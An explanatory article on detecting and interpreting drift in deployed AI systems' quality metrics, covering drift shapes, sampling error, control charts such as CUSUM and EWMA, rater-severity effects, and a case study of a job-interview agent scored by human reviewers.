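# Shapes of drift in deployed AI systems: sustained trends, oscillations and step changes, and how to respond to each

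## What is drift from a launch baseline, and what shapes can it take?

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually measure how well it does its job at launch and at intervals afterwards. Later readings seldom match the launch value exactly, partly by chance, because each reading covers only a sample of what the system did. Drift is a change in the underlying level of a measured quantity, relative to a reference level, beyond what sampling alone would produce. The study of drift draws on industrial quality control and on machine-learning research into changing data. Engineers now apply it to language models and to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks through software tools.

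A deployed system is everything that produces the behaviour users see: the model, its prompts, its tools, the data it retrieves, the serving software and the settings. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) studies cases where users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. It lists data pipelines, decision thresholds, software dependencies, interfaces and human-oversight procedures among the parts that can change a system's outputs or how users should interpret them. A team that logs only model versions will miss changes to many of these parts.

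The launch baseline is the level and normal spread of a metric, which the team records when the system goes live and then keeps fixed for comparison. In *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, AWS advises operators to build it from initial production data over a representative period, and notes that this level may differ from the release criteria. If a team required 85% to ship but then saw 90% in service, its baseline is 90%. Later readings, taken at regular intervals, form a metric series. The metric can be almost anything the team cares about. For generative and agentic systems, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the quality of generated text and retrieved documents, safety, reasoning and task execution.

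In a hypothetical example, 90% of a customer-support assistant's conversations pass the company's grading rubric at launch. Each week after that, graders score a random sample of 200 conversations and the team plots the share that passes. At the 90% baseline, about 20 of the 200 fail, and if the pass rate falls by five points, about 30 fail.

### Three shapes

Each weekly reading is the sum of three terms:

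$$y_t = b + s(t) + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the pass rate the graders report in week $t$ after launch, $b$ is the launch baseline, $s(t)$ is the shift away from it, and $e_t$ is noise, mostly due to which 200 conversations happened to be sampled. The shift $s(t)$ is zero every week if there is no drift. Otherwise it can take many forms, and three simple ones describe many cases.

- **Line:** $s(t) = \beta t$, where $\beta$ is the slope in points per week. This is the simplest monotonic drift, meaning drift that keeps going in one direction.
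- **Sinusoid:** $s(t) = A\sin(2\pi t/P + \varphi)$, where $A$ is the amplitude (the furthest the level gets from the baseline), $P$ is the period, and $\varphi$ marks the point in the cycle at which launch fell. This is the simplest oscillating drift.
- **Step:** $s(t) = 0$ before week $\tau$ and $s(t) = \Delta$ from week $\tau$ onwards. The step change has a size, $\Delta$, and a date, $\tau$.

These shapes are idealisations. Monotonic drift can slow down or level off, and a pass rate cannot fall in a straight line forever. The period of an oscillation can vary.

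Suppose the assistant's true pass rate, without noise, has fallen from 90% at launch to 85% in week 10. This could be the result of a steady decline of half a point a week, an oscillation of five points either side of 90% that starts downwards and repeats every eight weeks, or a single five-point drop in week 7.

| Shape | Week 5 | Week 10 | Week 14 | Week 24 | Expected extra failures in the graded samples, weeks 1–24 |
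|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 87.5% | 85% | 83% | 78% | 300 |
| Sinusoid | 93.5% | 85% | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| Step | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 180 |

Comparing only two dates can hide most of this drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a drift's magnitude, which is the distance between its start and end, from its path length, which is the total movement in between. Measured in points of pass rate, the line's magnitude and path length are both 12 by week 24, and the step's are both 5. The sinusoid has a magnitude of zero and a path length of 60, so a team that compared only launch and week 24 would conclude that the assistant had not drifted.

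The swing also complicates the baseline, because four weeks of launch data from such a cycle could average 87% or 93%, depending on when the system launched. The AWS guidance is to use a baseline that captures seasonal trends. This is sensible, but a newly launched system often hasn't run long enough to provide that data.

### Where a change can come from

The shift $s(t)$ describes a movement but not its cause, which can lie in the system, in its inputs and environment, or in the measurement.

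Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use a small model to separate changes in an agent's reliability from changes in how it is scored. They apply it to an AI agent that conducts live job interviews, and treat the agent's reliability as a hidden state, $\theta_t$. Each week, the state changes by the effect of any deliberate repair plus a random movement with a fixed variance. The random movement covers whatever the firm's records do not explain: unlogged configuration changes, a vendor's changes to a model that it serves under an unchanged name, and shifts in the people who use the agent. The firm sees only a score, which equals the hidden state plus the rater's severity plus noise. If a stricter rater joins, the average score falls while $\theta_t$ stays the same. This can also happen when the rater is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs.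 Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that a team that misreads such a fall may roll back a healthy product.

A change in inputs alone can also cause drift. Suppose that at launch 80% of support conversations were simple and 20% were hard. The assistant passed 95% of the simple ones and 70% of the hard ones, for an overall pass rate of 90%. If the share of hard conversations doubles to 40%, the overall rate falls to 85%, even though the assistant handles each kind as well as before.

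Machine-learning researchers call this change in the distribution of inputs, $p(X)$, data drift. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in the relationship between inputs and the right outputs, $p(y \mid X)$. If the company shortens its refund window from 60 days to 30, a reply that was correct in March is wrong in April, even if customers ask the same questions. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. If the news portal gets a new editor and the writing style changes, the inputs have drifted but the reader's interests are the same. If the reader buys a flat and starts looking for a holiday home, the same articles become irrelevant.

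In the wide sense, concept drift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs:

$$p_{t_0}(X,y) \neq p_{t_1}(X,y)$$

Gama and colleagues use this as their formal definition, then call the narrow case "real" concept drift and the change in inputs "virtual" drift. Both terms describe changes in the data a model receives, whereas drift from a launch baseline is a change in a metric. Inputs can change without affecting the pass rate, and a vendor's model swap can change the pass rate while the customers and their questions stay the same.

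The shape of a drift narrows the search for its cause but seldom identifies it, because similar movements in the data can have different causes. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that such cases may need quite different adaptation. In one of their examples, doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients. If the share of severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the drug works as it did before for a patient of given severity. A model that relearned the link would be fitting the new mix of patients rather than a change in the drug's effect.

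### The older vocabulary

"Monotonic, oscillating, step change" is a working classification, not a standard one. Its nearest precedent is in process control. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Synthetic Control Chart Time Series* (1999) contains 600 artificial control charts, which plot a process measurement over time, in six classes: normal, cyclic, increasing trend, decreasing trend, upward shift and downward shift. Ignoring direction, these six classes reduce to a stable process and the three shapes above. The classes can be hard to tell apart even in clean artificial data. The UCI KDD Archive's page for the same charts, also titled *Synthetic Control Chart Time Series* (1999), warns that trends and shifts in the same direction "will often be confused", as will normal and cyclic charts.

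Research on concept drift uses four other words, which Gama and colleagues illustrate with changes in a data mean.

A step change corresponds to sudden (or abrupt) drift, which is a switch from one state to another, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Webb and colleagues let users choose the maximum duration that counts as sudden for each application. For example, a change that takes three days is a step for a team that checks its pass rate once a week.

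Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. It corresponds to monotonic drift, and Webb and colleagues formally define it accordingly, as drift in which the distance from the old state never shrinks and the distance to the new one never grows.

Gama and colleagues use "gradual drift" to mean that the old and new states alternate for a while, with the new one appearing increasingly often. A staged rollout is an example. Suppose a new version of the support assistant passes 85% of its conversations, the old one passes 90%, and the company moves traffic to the new version in equal weekly portions. The overall pass rate then falls in what looks like a straight line, reaching 87.5% at the halfway point, even though each conversation was handled by either the old version or the new one. The weekly average cannot distinguish this from incremental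 drift, but pass rates split by version would.

In recurring drift, an earlier state returns. Oscillating drift is one kind, and a sinusoid is the special case of oscillation with a smooth path and a fixed period. Webb and colleagues reserve "cyclical" for states that return in a set order, such as the seasons. They note that recurrence can also be irregular. For example, a person may use a phone app differently at home and at work, so the pattern changes whenever that person arrives at either place.

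Authors use these terms differently, so readers should check each paper's definitions. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors, lists "stepwise drift" as a synonym for incremental drift, which is slow and so nearly the opposite of a step change. It also lists "concept shift" both for sudden drift and for any change in $p(y \mid X)$. Webb and colleagues define "gradual" drift as any transition without a large jump in a short time, which differs from the definition Gama and colleagues use. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), "baseline behavioural drift" means the variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt. In the equation above, that variation is part of the noise $e_t$, not drift.

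### What the three shapes leave out

A temporary hump fits none of these shapes. For example, a courier strike might fill the support queue with delivery complaints and push the pass rate down to 80% for two weeks. This is not a step, because the new level doesn't hold, or an oscillation, because nothing suggests that it will recur. Webb and colleagues call a very short episode of this kind a blip, and give online shops' Cyber Monday sales as an example. They add that a learning system that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy if it fails to restore the old model afterwards. A single odd reading is an outlier, which Gama and colleagues do not count as drift.

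A random walk is harder to recognise. Each week's level is last week's plus a random movement up or down, with no preferred direction and no pull back towards the baseline. If the typical weekly movement (its standard deviation) is one point, the typical distance from the baseline after 25 weeks is five points, because the variances add, so the distance grows with the square root of time. Such a series can fall for months and look like a linear trend, but its past slope doesn't help predict the next month. Zhang and Esposito assume this kind of movement between repairs. They report that their estimate of its rate is imprecise and reflects a small number of step-like changes, so a random-walk model may be averaging over a few jumps.

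The spread can also grow while the mean stays the same. Suppose the assistant's weekly readings range from 86% to 94% in spring and from 80% to 100% by autumn, with a mean of about 90% in both seasons. The typical size of $e_t$ has grown, and a monitor that tracks only the mean will miss it. This is one reason to record the normal spread along with the baseline level.

Real series also combine shapes, for instance a step followed by a slow recovery. Gama and colleagues observe that mixtures are common in practice, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an earlier overview with much the same four types, allows for infinitely many patterns in an endless stream of data. The three shapes are still useful because they lead to different expectations about the next month.

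### The same five points

Suppose the support team meets in week 10, when the pass rate is 85%, and has already ruled out noise and a change in grading.

If the decline is steady, the figure will keep falling below 85%. After four more weeks of discussion it would be 83%, so a new reference level set at 85% would be out of date almost as soon as the team agreed on it. The team has to look for an ongoing process, perhaps help-centre articles going stale as the product changes, rather than a single event.

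If the change is a step, each week of waiting adds the same number of failures, about ten extra in each graded sample. The team can look for the cause in what happened around week 7. It might be a fault in a release or a deliberate change, such as a rule that the assistant must hand more cases to human staff, which the rubric counts as failures. If the change was deliberate, 85% could be the correct level for the system the company now wants.

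If the pass rate is at the low point of an eight-week swing, it will be back at 90% in week 12 even if nobody changes the assistant. If the team rewrites the prompt in week 10, the rate will climb ten points by week 14 and the rewrite will appear to have worked, even if it did nothing. By week 18 the rate will be at 85% again.

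## How can a real change be told from noise?

Before debating what 85% meant, the support team had to rule out noise. To do that, it needed to know how much a reading usually differs from the true pass rate when nothing has changed, and how many readings the team had checked.

### The error in one reading

Score each graded conversation 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the true pass rate is $p$, the average score is also $p$. A single score lies $1-p$ above that average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

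$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of passes in $n$ conversations has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ gives the pass rate, and divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's pass rate and the true one:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every evaluation score. For the support assistant, with a true rate of 90% and 200 conversations, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of readings should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or between 85.8% and 94.2%.

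A reading of 85%, or 30 failures in 200, is 2.4 standard errors below the 90% baseline. If the true rate is still 90%, the chance of a reading this low or lower is about 1.6%, so a team whose assistant hasn't changed should expect one about every 60 weeks. The 1.6% is not the chance that the assistant is unchanged.

The baseline is also an estimate. If it came from a single week of 200 conversations, both readings contribute error and the standard error of the difference between them is 3.0 points, so a five-point fall is only 1.7 standard errors. With a baseline from ten such weeks, the standard error of the difference drops to 2.2 points. The examples below treat the 90% baseline as known.

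### Why real readings vary more than the formula

The formula assumes that each conversation is an independent draw, which is rarely true of live traffic. If the order-tracking tool is slow on a Tuesday, many of Tuesday's conversations will fail for the same reason.

Suppose graders read 40 conversations on each of five working days, and the true pass rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three points. Sampling 200 conversations contributes about 4.5 squared points to the variance of the measured weekly pass rate, and the daily variation, averaged over five days, adds $3^2/5 = 1.8$. The standard error is therefore 2.5 points, instead of the 2.1 it would be if the true rate were constant.

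This seemingly small difference matters a lot for rare events. If the team uses the simple formula to set a limit three standard errors from the baseline, the limit is really only about 2.5 standard errors away. False alarms then come about once every 90 weeks instead of once every 370.

Grading more conversations from the same five days doesn't remove the error caused by day-to-day variation. At 1,000 conversations a week, the simple formula, which ignores that variation, gives a standard error of 0.9 points, but the true figure is 1.6.

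Miller measured a similar effect on three published test sets whose questions come in related groups, or clusters. The standard error that allows for the clusters was 1.10 times the one that ignores them on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. The correction can therefore be large, but these ratios describe related questions rather than days of traffic, so a team can't apply them directly to a live system.

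A better approach is to measure the spread of the baseline readings directly. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, gives a method for single readings. It averages the absolute differences between consecutive readings, then divides by 1.128 to estimate the spread. This estimate includes variation from shared causes, which the pass-rate formula leaves out, provided that those causes change from one reading to the next.

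The method needs many readings. NIST quotes a rule of thumb from Walter Shewhart, who sketched the first modern control chart in 1924, that it takes at least 25 samples of four readings each to conclude that a process is stable. With only 25 readings, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 14%. If it is 14% too low, limits meant to produce a false alarm every 370 readings will produce one about every 100.

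### New conversations or a fixed test set

Many teams also rerun a fixed set of test conversations. The readings from such a set vary for a different reason. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

$x$ is the chance that the system passes a given question, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ reflects which questions happened to be sampled. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the variance in the score when the system answers the same question repeatedly, averaged over questions. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a system can pass a question on Monday and fail the same question on Tuesday.

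Suppose the assistant always passes 80% of possible conversations and passes the other 20% half the time. Its overall pass rate is 90%. The question part of the variance is 0.04 and the answer part is 0.05, for a total of $p(1-p) = 0.09$.

If the team draws 200 new conversations each week, both parts vary and the standard error is 2.1 points. If it reruns the same 200, only the answer part varies, and the readings move by about 1.6 points. The choice of questions still shifts every reading by the same amount, typically 1.4 points. A fixed set is therefore better for detecting changes in the system than for estimating how well the system serves customers, and it can't show a change in what customers ask.

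The team can further reduce the variance from the answers by running each test conversation several times and averaging the results. With four runs each, the week-to-week error falls to 0.8 points. The 200 averages still count as 200 observations, because four answers to one question aren't independent draws. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and can move variance from the answers to the questions instead of removing it.

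*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. It cites Miller's threefold ratio as support. It links the ratio to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage.

### The cost of looking often

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm on 5% of readings when nothing has changed. Many people accept that rate for a single comparison, but a team that checks one metric every week for a year makes 52 comparisons and has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

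Dashboards multiply the problem. If a team tracks 20 independent metrics and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm in a given week is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

At least one alarm goes off in 64% of weeks, and the average is one alarm a week. Real metrics often move together, which bunches the alarms into fewer weeks but doesn't change the average.

To keep the weekly chance of any false alarm near 5%, the team must test each of the 20 metrics at about 0.25%. Limits set at three standard errors give almost exactly this rate, since 0.27% of normally distributed readings, or about one in 370, fall outside them. That means one false alarm about every seven years for a single weekly metric, and about one every 18 weeks for 20 metrics.

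The figure of 370 relies on the normal curve, which is symmetrical. A pass rate near 90% is slightly skewed, because it has more room to fall than to rise. For the assistant, the exact chance of a reading below the lower limit is 0.29% a week, about double the 0.135% that the normal curve gives for one side. NIST describes the same effect for skewed measurements in general.

### Three monitors

Suppose the step in week 7 had been three points, from 90% to 87%, instead of five. The table shows invented readings for 12 weeks and two running figures that the next paragraphs explain.

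| Week | Pass rate | CUSUM (alarm above 10.6) | Moving average (alarm below 87.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.0 | 90.3% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 1.4 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 0.0 | 89.9% |
| 4 | 93.0% | 0.0 | 90.5% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 0.0 | 90.2% |
| 6 | 88.5% | 0.4 | 89.9% |
| 7 | 88.0% | 1.4 | 89.5% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 5.8 | 88.5% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 5.3 | 88.7% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 8.2 | 88.2% |
| 11 | 90.0% | 7.1 | 88.5% |
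| 12 | 84.5% | 11.6 | 87.7% |

#### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart compares each reading with fixed limits, usually three standard errors either side of the baseline $b$:

$$b \pm 3\,SE = 90 \pm 6.4$$

The limits are 83.6% and 96.4%. The lowest reading in the table is 84.5%, so the chart gives no alarm, although the true rate has been three points lower for six weeks. At a true rate of 87%, only about 9% of weekly readings would fall below the lower limit, and at 85% only about 30% would.

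Engineers sometimes add the Western Electric rules, which also give an alarm when two out of three readings are more than two standard errors from the baseline on the same side, when four out of five are more than one standard error away on the same side, or when eight in a row are on the same side. None of these rules triggers in the 12 weeks above. NIST reports that adding them raises the false-alarm rate from one in 371 readings to about one in 92.

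#### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the readings fall short of the baseline, minus a small allowance $k$ each time:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + (b - y_t) - k)$$

The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. A second total, with the sign of $b - y_t$ reversed, detects rises. The table shows only the total for falls.

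A common choice is to set the allowance $k$ at half a standard error and the limit $h$ at five standard errors. For the assistant, $k$ is 1.06 points and $h$ is 10.6. In week 8, the reading is 5.5 points below the baseline. The team subtracts $k$ and adds the remaining 4.4 points to the previous total of 1.4, which gives 5.8. In week 11, the reading equals the baseline of 90%, so the total falls by 1.06. The total passes $h$ in week 12, on the sixth reading after the step.

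The allowance should be half the shift the team most wants to catch. The total then rises when a reading is below the midpoint between the old and new levels, where it is more likely under the new level, and falls when a reading is above it. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that, among charts that go equally long between false alarms, this choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of that size.

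Without the floor at zero, a run of good readings would offset later bad ones and hide a decline. The floor also helps date the change. The total was last at zero in week 5, which suggests that the fall began soon after. The true step came in week 7. To estimate the new level, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, divides the total at the alarm by the number of readings since it was last zero, then adds the allowance. Here that is 11.6/7 + 1.06, or 2.7 points below the baseline, which puts the new level at 87.3%.

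#### The moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, dates from a 1959 paper by Roberts. Each week, the team blends the new reading with the previous average:

$$z_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}, \qquad z_0 = b$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. In week 8, the average is 0.2 × 84.5% + 0.8 × 89.5% = 88.5%.

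Averaging makes this figure much steadier than a single reading, so it can have tighter limits. For independent readings, adding up the squared weights gives a long-run variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_t) = \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\,SE^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the fraction is 1/9, so the average's standard error is a third of a single reading's, or 0.7 points. The textbook chapter sets the limits at 2.938 of these standard errors to match the CUSUM's false-alarm rate. The assistant's lower limit is therefore 87.9%. The average falls to 87.7% in week 12, the same week that the CUSUM gives its alarm.

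An exponentially weighted moving average varies less at first, when it includes few readings, so the correct control limits start narrower and widen over time. Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, recommend using these exact limits early on because they greatly improve detection of a process that was off target from the start. The notes also warn against applying the Western Electric rules to the averages. Each average contains most of the previous one, so a run on one side of the baseline is far less surprising than it would be with independent readings.

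The moving average also estimates the current level directly, which makes it easier to explain to colleagues than a cumulative sum. The ISO standard for these charts (ISO, 2016) includes an annex on monitoring a proportion of nonconforming units, which is the same kind of metric as a failure rate.

### Why small deviations add up

No reading after week 6 in the table would justify an alarm by itself, but the readings from weeks 7 to 12 fall a total of 17.5 points below the 90% baseline. If the true rate were still 90%, the random errors in those six readings would partly cancel, and their sum would typically be only about 5.2 points from zero.

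In general, a shift of $\delta$ contributes $m\delta$ to the sum of $m$ readings, while independent noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{m\delta}{\sqrt{m}\,SE} = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{\delta}{SE}$$

A shift of one standard error is hard to see in a single reading. If it persists over nine readings, it adds up to three times the noise in their sum.

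The team can't look back, pick the worst stretch and test it as if it had chosen those weeks in advance, because one of the many possible stretches will often look bad by chance. The CUSUM searches over starting dates automatically, and its high limit allows for that search.

### How long until an alarm?

The standard measure for comparing monitors is the average run length, the average number of readings until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift.

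For a Shewhart chart, the average run length is one divided by the chance of an alarm on each reading. With no change, that is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. After a fall of one standard error, the lower limit is only two standard errors from the new level. The chance of crossing it is 2.3%, so the average run length is 44. The calculation is harder for the other two charts because each figure depends on earlier ones, so statisticians use numerical methods.

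The table below gives the textbook chapter's results for charts that detect both increases and decreases. The CUSUM and the moving average have the same settings as in the example.

| Shift in standard errors | Shift for the assistant | Shewhart | CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 points | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 2.1 points | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.2 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
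| 3 | 6.4 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and the moving average take about 10 weeks on average to detect a fall of one standard error, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and they raise fewer false alarms. The choice between the two hardly matters here, so a team can reasonably pick whichever it finds easier to run.

CUSUM loses this advantage when the shift is large. At three standard errors, a Shewhart chart is slightly faster because one extreme reading is enough to trigger an alarm. Operators often run both charts together for this reason, though the combination produces more false alarms than either chart alone.

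NIST's table shows the same run lengths after a shift of one standard error: 44 readings for the Shewhart chart and 10.4 for a CUSUM with the same settings. But with no change, it gives 930 for the CUSUM, twice the textbook's 465, probably because this figure is for a CUSUM that watches only one direction. NIST's Shewhart figure of 371 covers both directions, so comparing it with the 930 would overstate the CUSUM's advantage.

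These are averages, and individual run lengths vary widely. A Shewhart chart with an average of 370 weeks between false alarms still has a 13% chance of producing one in its first year.

A team can also make a CUSUM more sensitive just after a repair, to learn quickly whether the repair failed. The textbook describes Lucas and Crosier's method of starting the totals at half the alarm limit instead of zero. If the level is still one standard error off, this cuts the average wait for an alarm from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

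All of these figures are for a shift that happens at once and then holds. The charts also respond to other shapes, and the ISO (2021) standard for CUSUM charts covers step, drifting and cyclic changes. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of the shape of the change, which takes separate tests to establish.

### When readings are correlated

The run lengths above also assume that each week's noise is independent of the next. NIST states this assumption for its moving-average tables, and SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics package, states it for the published calculations it relies on. The assumption is often false for live systems. A backlog of late deliveries can lower the assistant's pass rate for several weeks, and a product launch can bring an unusual mix of questions for a month.

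Suppose the correlation between one week's reading and the next is 0.5, and that it halves with each further week. The readings have the same spread as before, but bad weeks now tend to follow bad weeks, so errors cancel less and the moving average varies more. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its true standard error is about 1.5 times the figure from the formula.

The limits at 2.938 standard errors are then effectively at 1.9. Over a long period with no real change, the average would fall outside them about 5.4% of the time instead of 0.3%. The CUSUM has the same weakness because it also relies on independent errors cancelling out. A team expecting a textbook average run length of 465 would get false alarms far more often than once every 465 points.

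Correlation between successive readings affects a Shewhart chart less if the team knows the true spread, because the chart tests each reading separately. But the usual estimate of that spread can be too low, because it is based on the average difference between neighbouring readings, which shrinks when they are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, NIST's method would underestimate the standard deviation by about 29%. Limits meant to give a false alarm on one reading in 370 would then give one on about one in 30.

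The team can check for this by calculating the correlation between successive baseline readings. If it is clearly positive, they can widen the limits, which slows detection, or fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors instead. Taking more frequent readings won't solve the problem, because seven daily readings affected by the same backlog contain less information than seven independent ones.

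Correlation also makes the distinction between noise and drift less clear. If two-week dips like the one from the courier strike happened several times a year, they would be part of the normal spread, and a baseline that included a few of them would have suitably wide limits. Whether a single dip should trigger an alarm depends on whether the team wants to act on changes that short.

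## Could the measurement have changed instead of the system?

A control chart monitors a score, which depends on the grader as well as on what the system did. The CUSUM alarm would still have gone off in week 12 if the assistant had stayed at 90% and the company had switched to stricter graders in week 7.

In research on exams and other rated work, "severity" is a rater's tendency to score the same work lower than other raters would. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a standard statistical model of ratings to language model evaluation and treats severity as a threshold. In its hate-speech example, a more severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful.

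### How an unchanged system can appear to drift

Suppose the assistant never changes, but grader A would pass 90% of its conversations and grader B would pass 80% of the same ones.

- **Step:** B takes over half of the grading in week 7. The pass rate drops from 90% to 85% and stays there.
- **Line:** B takes over another 5% of the grading each week. The pass rate falls by half a point a week and reaches 85% in week 10.
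- **Oscillation:** A and B take turns, two weeks at a time. The pass rate swings between 90% and 80%.

With several raters, the average score in Zhang and Esposito's model is

$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\gamma_r + \bar{\varepsilon}_t$$

As before, $\theta_t$ is the system's hidden state and the last term is noise. In the sum, $s_{rt}$ is the share of the sample that rater $r$ scored in week $t$, and $\gamma_r$ is that rater's effect on the score (negative for a strict rater). In all three examples above, only the shares change.

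A new version of an LLM judge usually produces a step in the scores because it replaces the old one all at once. An edited rubric also produces a step if every grader adopts it on the same day, but a gradual shift if they adopt it one by one. A single rater can also become stricter over months. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common statistical models of ratings assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which the work arrives. An analyst using such a model would mistake a slow change in the rater for a change in the work.

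Changes in the mix of users can have similar effects. In the earlier example of simple and hard conversations, the pass rate would swing between 95% and 85% if the share of hard ones rose and fell between zero and 40% over eight weeks. Customers really would have more failed conversations in the bad weeks, so the swing isn't a scoring error, but a rollback wouldn't help because the system hasn't changed.

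### A job-interview agent, March to August 2026

Zhang and Esposito's working paper shows how large these effects can be in a live system, an agent called Zara that interviews job applicants by voice and video for micro1. The firm recruits people for AI-training and other remote work. The study isn't an outside evaluation, because micro1 listed Esposito as its chief economist when it published *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) in July.

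Between late March and late August, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. Their rubric covered nine areas, including latency, interruptions and frozen video. The study's main index is the average of the nine scores, measured in standard deviations across individual recordings. Reviewers separately flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the picture.

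Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch.

#### Separating the reviewers from the agent

The analysis depends on this overlap. Within a batch, A and B scored the same agent over the same period, so the average gap between their scores estimates the difference in their severity if neither received harder interviews. A scored interviews in every batch, which links the batches over time.

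One regression estimates both sets of effects together, with a coefficient for each batch and one for each reviewer. It sets reviewer A's coefficient to zero, so each batch coefficient is the average score A would be expected to give that batch.

These estimates still contain sampling noise, so a second stage smooths them. It treats the agent's true level as a random walk, estimates how fast that level moves, and averages each batch's estimate with those of neighbouring batches, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An estimated speed of zero would produce a flat line, while a very high speed would leave the batch estimates almost unchanged.

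Reviewer B scored the agent 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did. Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variation in individual scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The reviewer therefore predicted an interview's score far better than the time of the interview did.

The raw index had almost no trend, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. With the reviewer adjustment, it rose by 0.102 a month, and the smoothed index gained 0.53 between 29 March and 10 August.

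The two trends differ because B started scoring while the agent was improving. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. Between 9 May, when A was still scoring alone, and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

A single correction for B's strictness wouldn't have been enough, because the gap between A and B varied by measure. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed on frozen video. B flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points. Raters differ most when judging matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

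#### What the adjusted scores showed

The index moved mainly in a few steps. It rose by about 0.2 around a release in April and about 0.1 around one in late July. The largest step, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release to production. Zhang and Esposito's data can't show whether an unlogged change, a vendor update or a different mix of applicants caused it.

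The timing is a little suspicious, because reviewer B joined in the batch just before the jump. The adjustment assumes a constant gap of 0.79 between the reviewers, but the measured gap was 0.66 on 21 May and 0.53 on 1 June. Adding 0.79 to B's scores in both batches therefore raises the second batch too much. Based on the published figures, this error accounts for roughly 0.07 of the 0.34 step, so most of the step remains.

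When the model allowed jumps of any size at the releases and in late May, the remaining data were consistent with no other movement. But with only 14 batches, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out slow drift between the jumps.

The smoothed critical-failure rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. A straight line fitted to this period would show only a modest decline. The index also rose after the April release, so a team that tracked only the index would have seen an improvement while critical failures became more common.

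Some of those failures may not have been the agent's fault. The developers found that when a candidate reconnected during an interview, the system could start a second recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer watching the damaged file might reasonably have marked the interview as failed.

#### How far the adjustment can be trusted

Severity wasn't exactly constant. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches they shared, more than sampling noise would explain. But B was stricter every time, and A's scores alone show a rise of 0.124 a month, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

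Shared drift is harder to exclude because comparing overlapping raters can't reveal it. If A and B both grew more lenient by the same amount over the summer, the gap between their scores would not change, but the agent would appear to improve.

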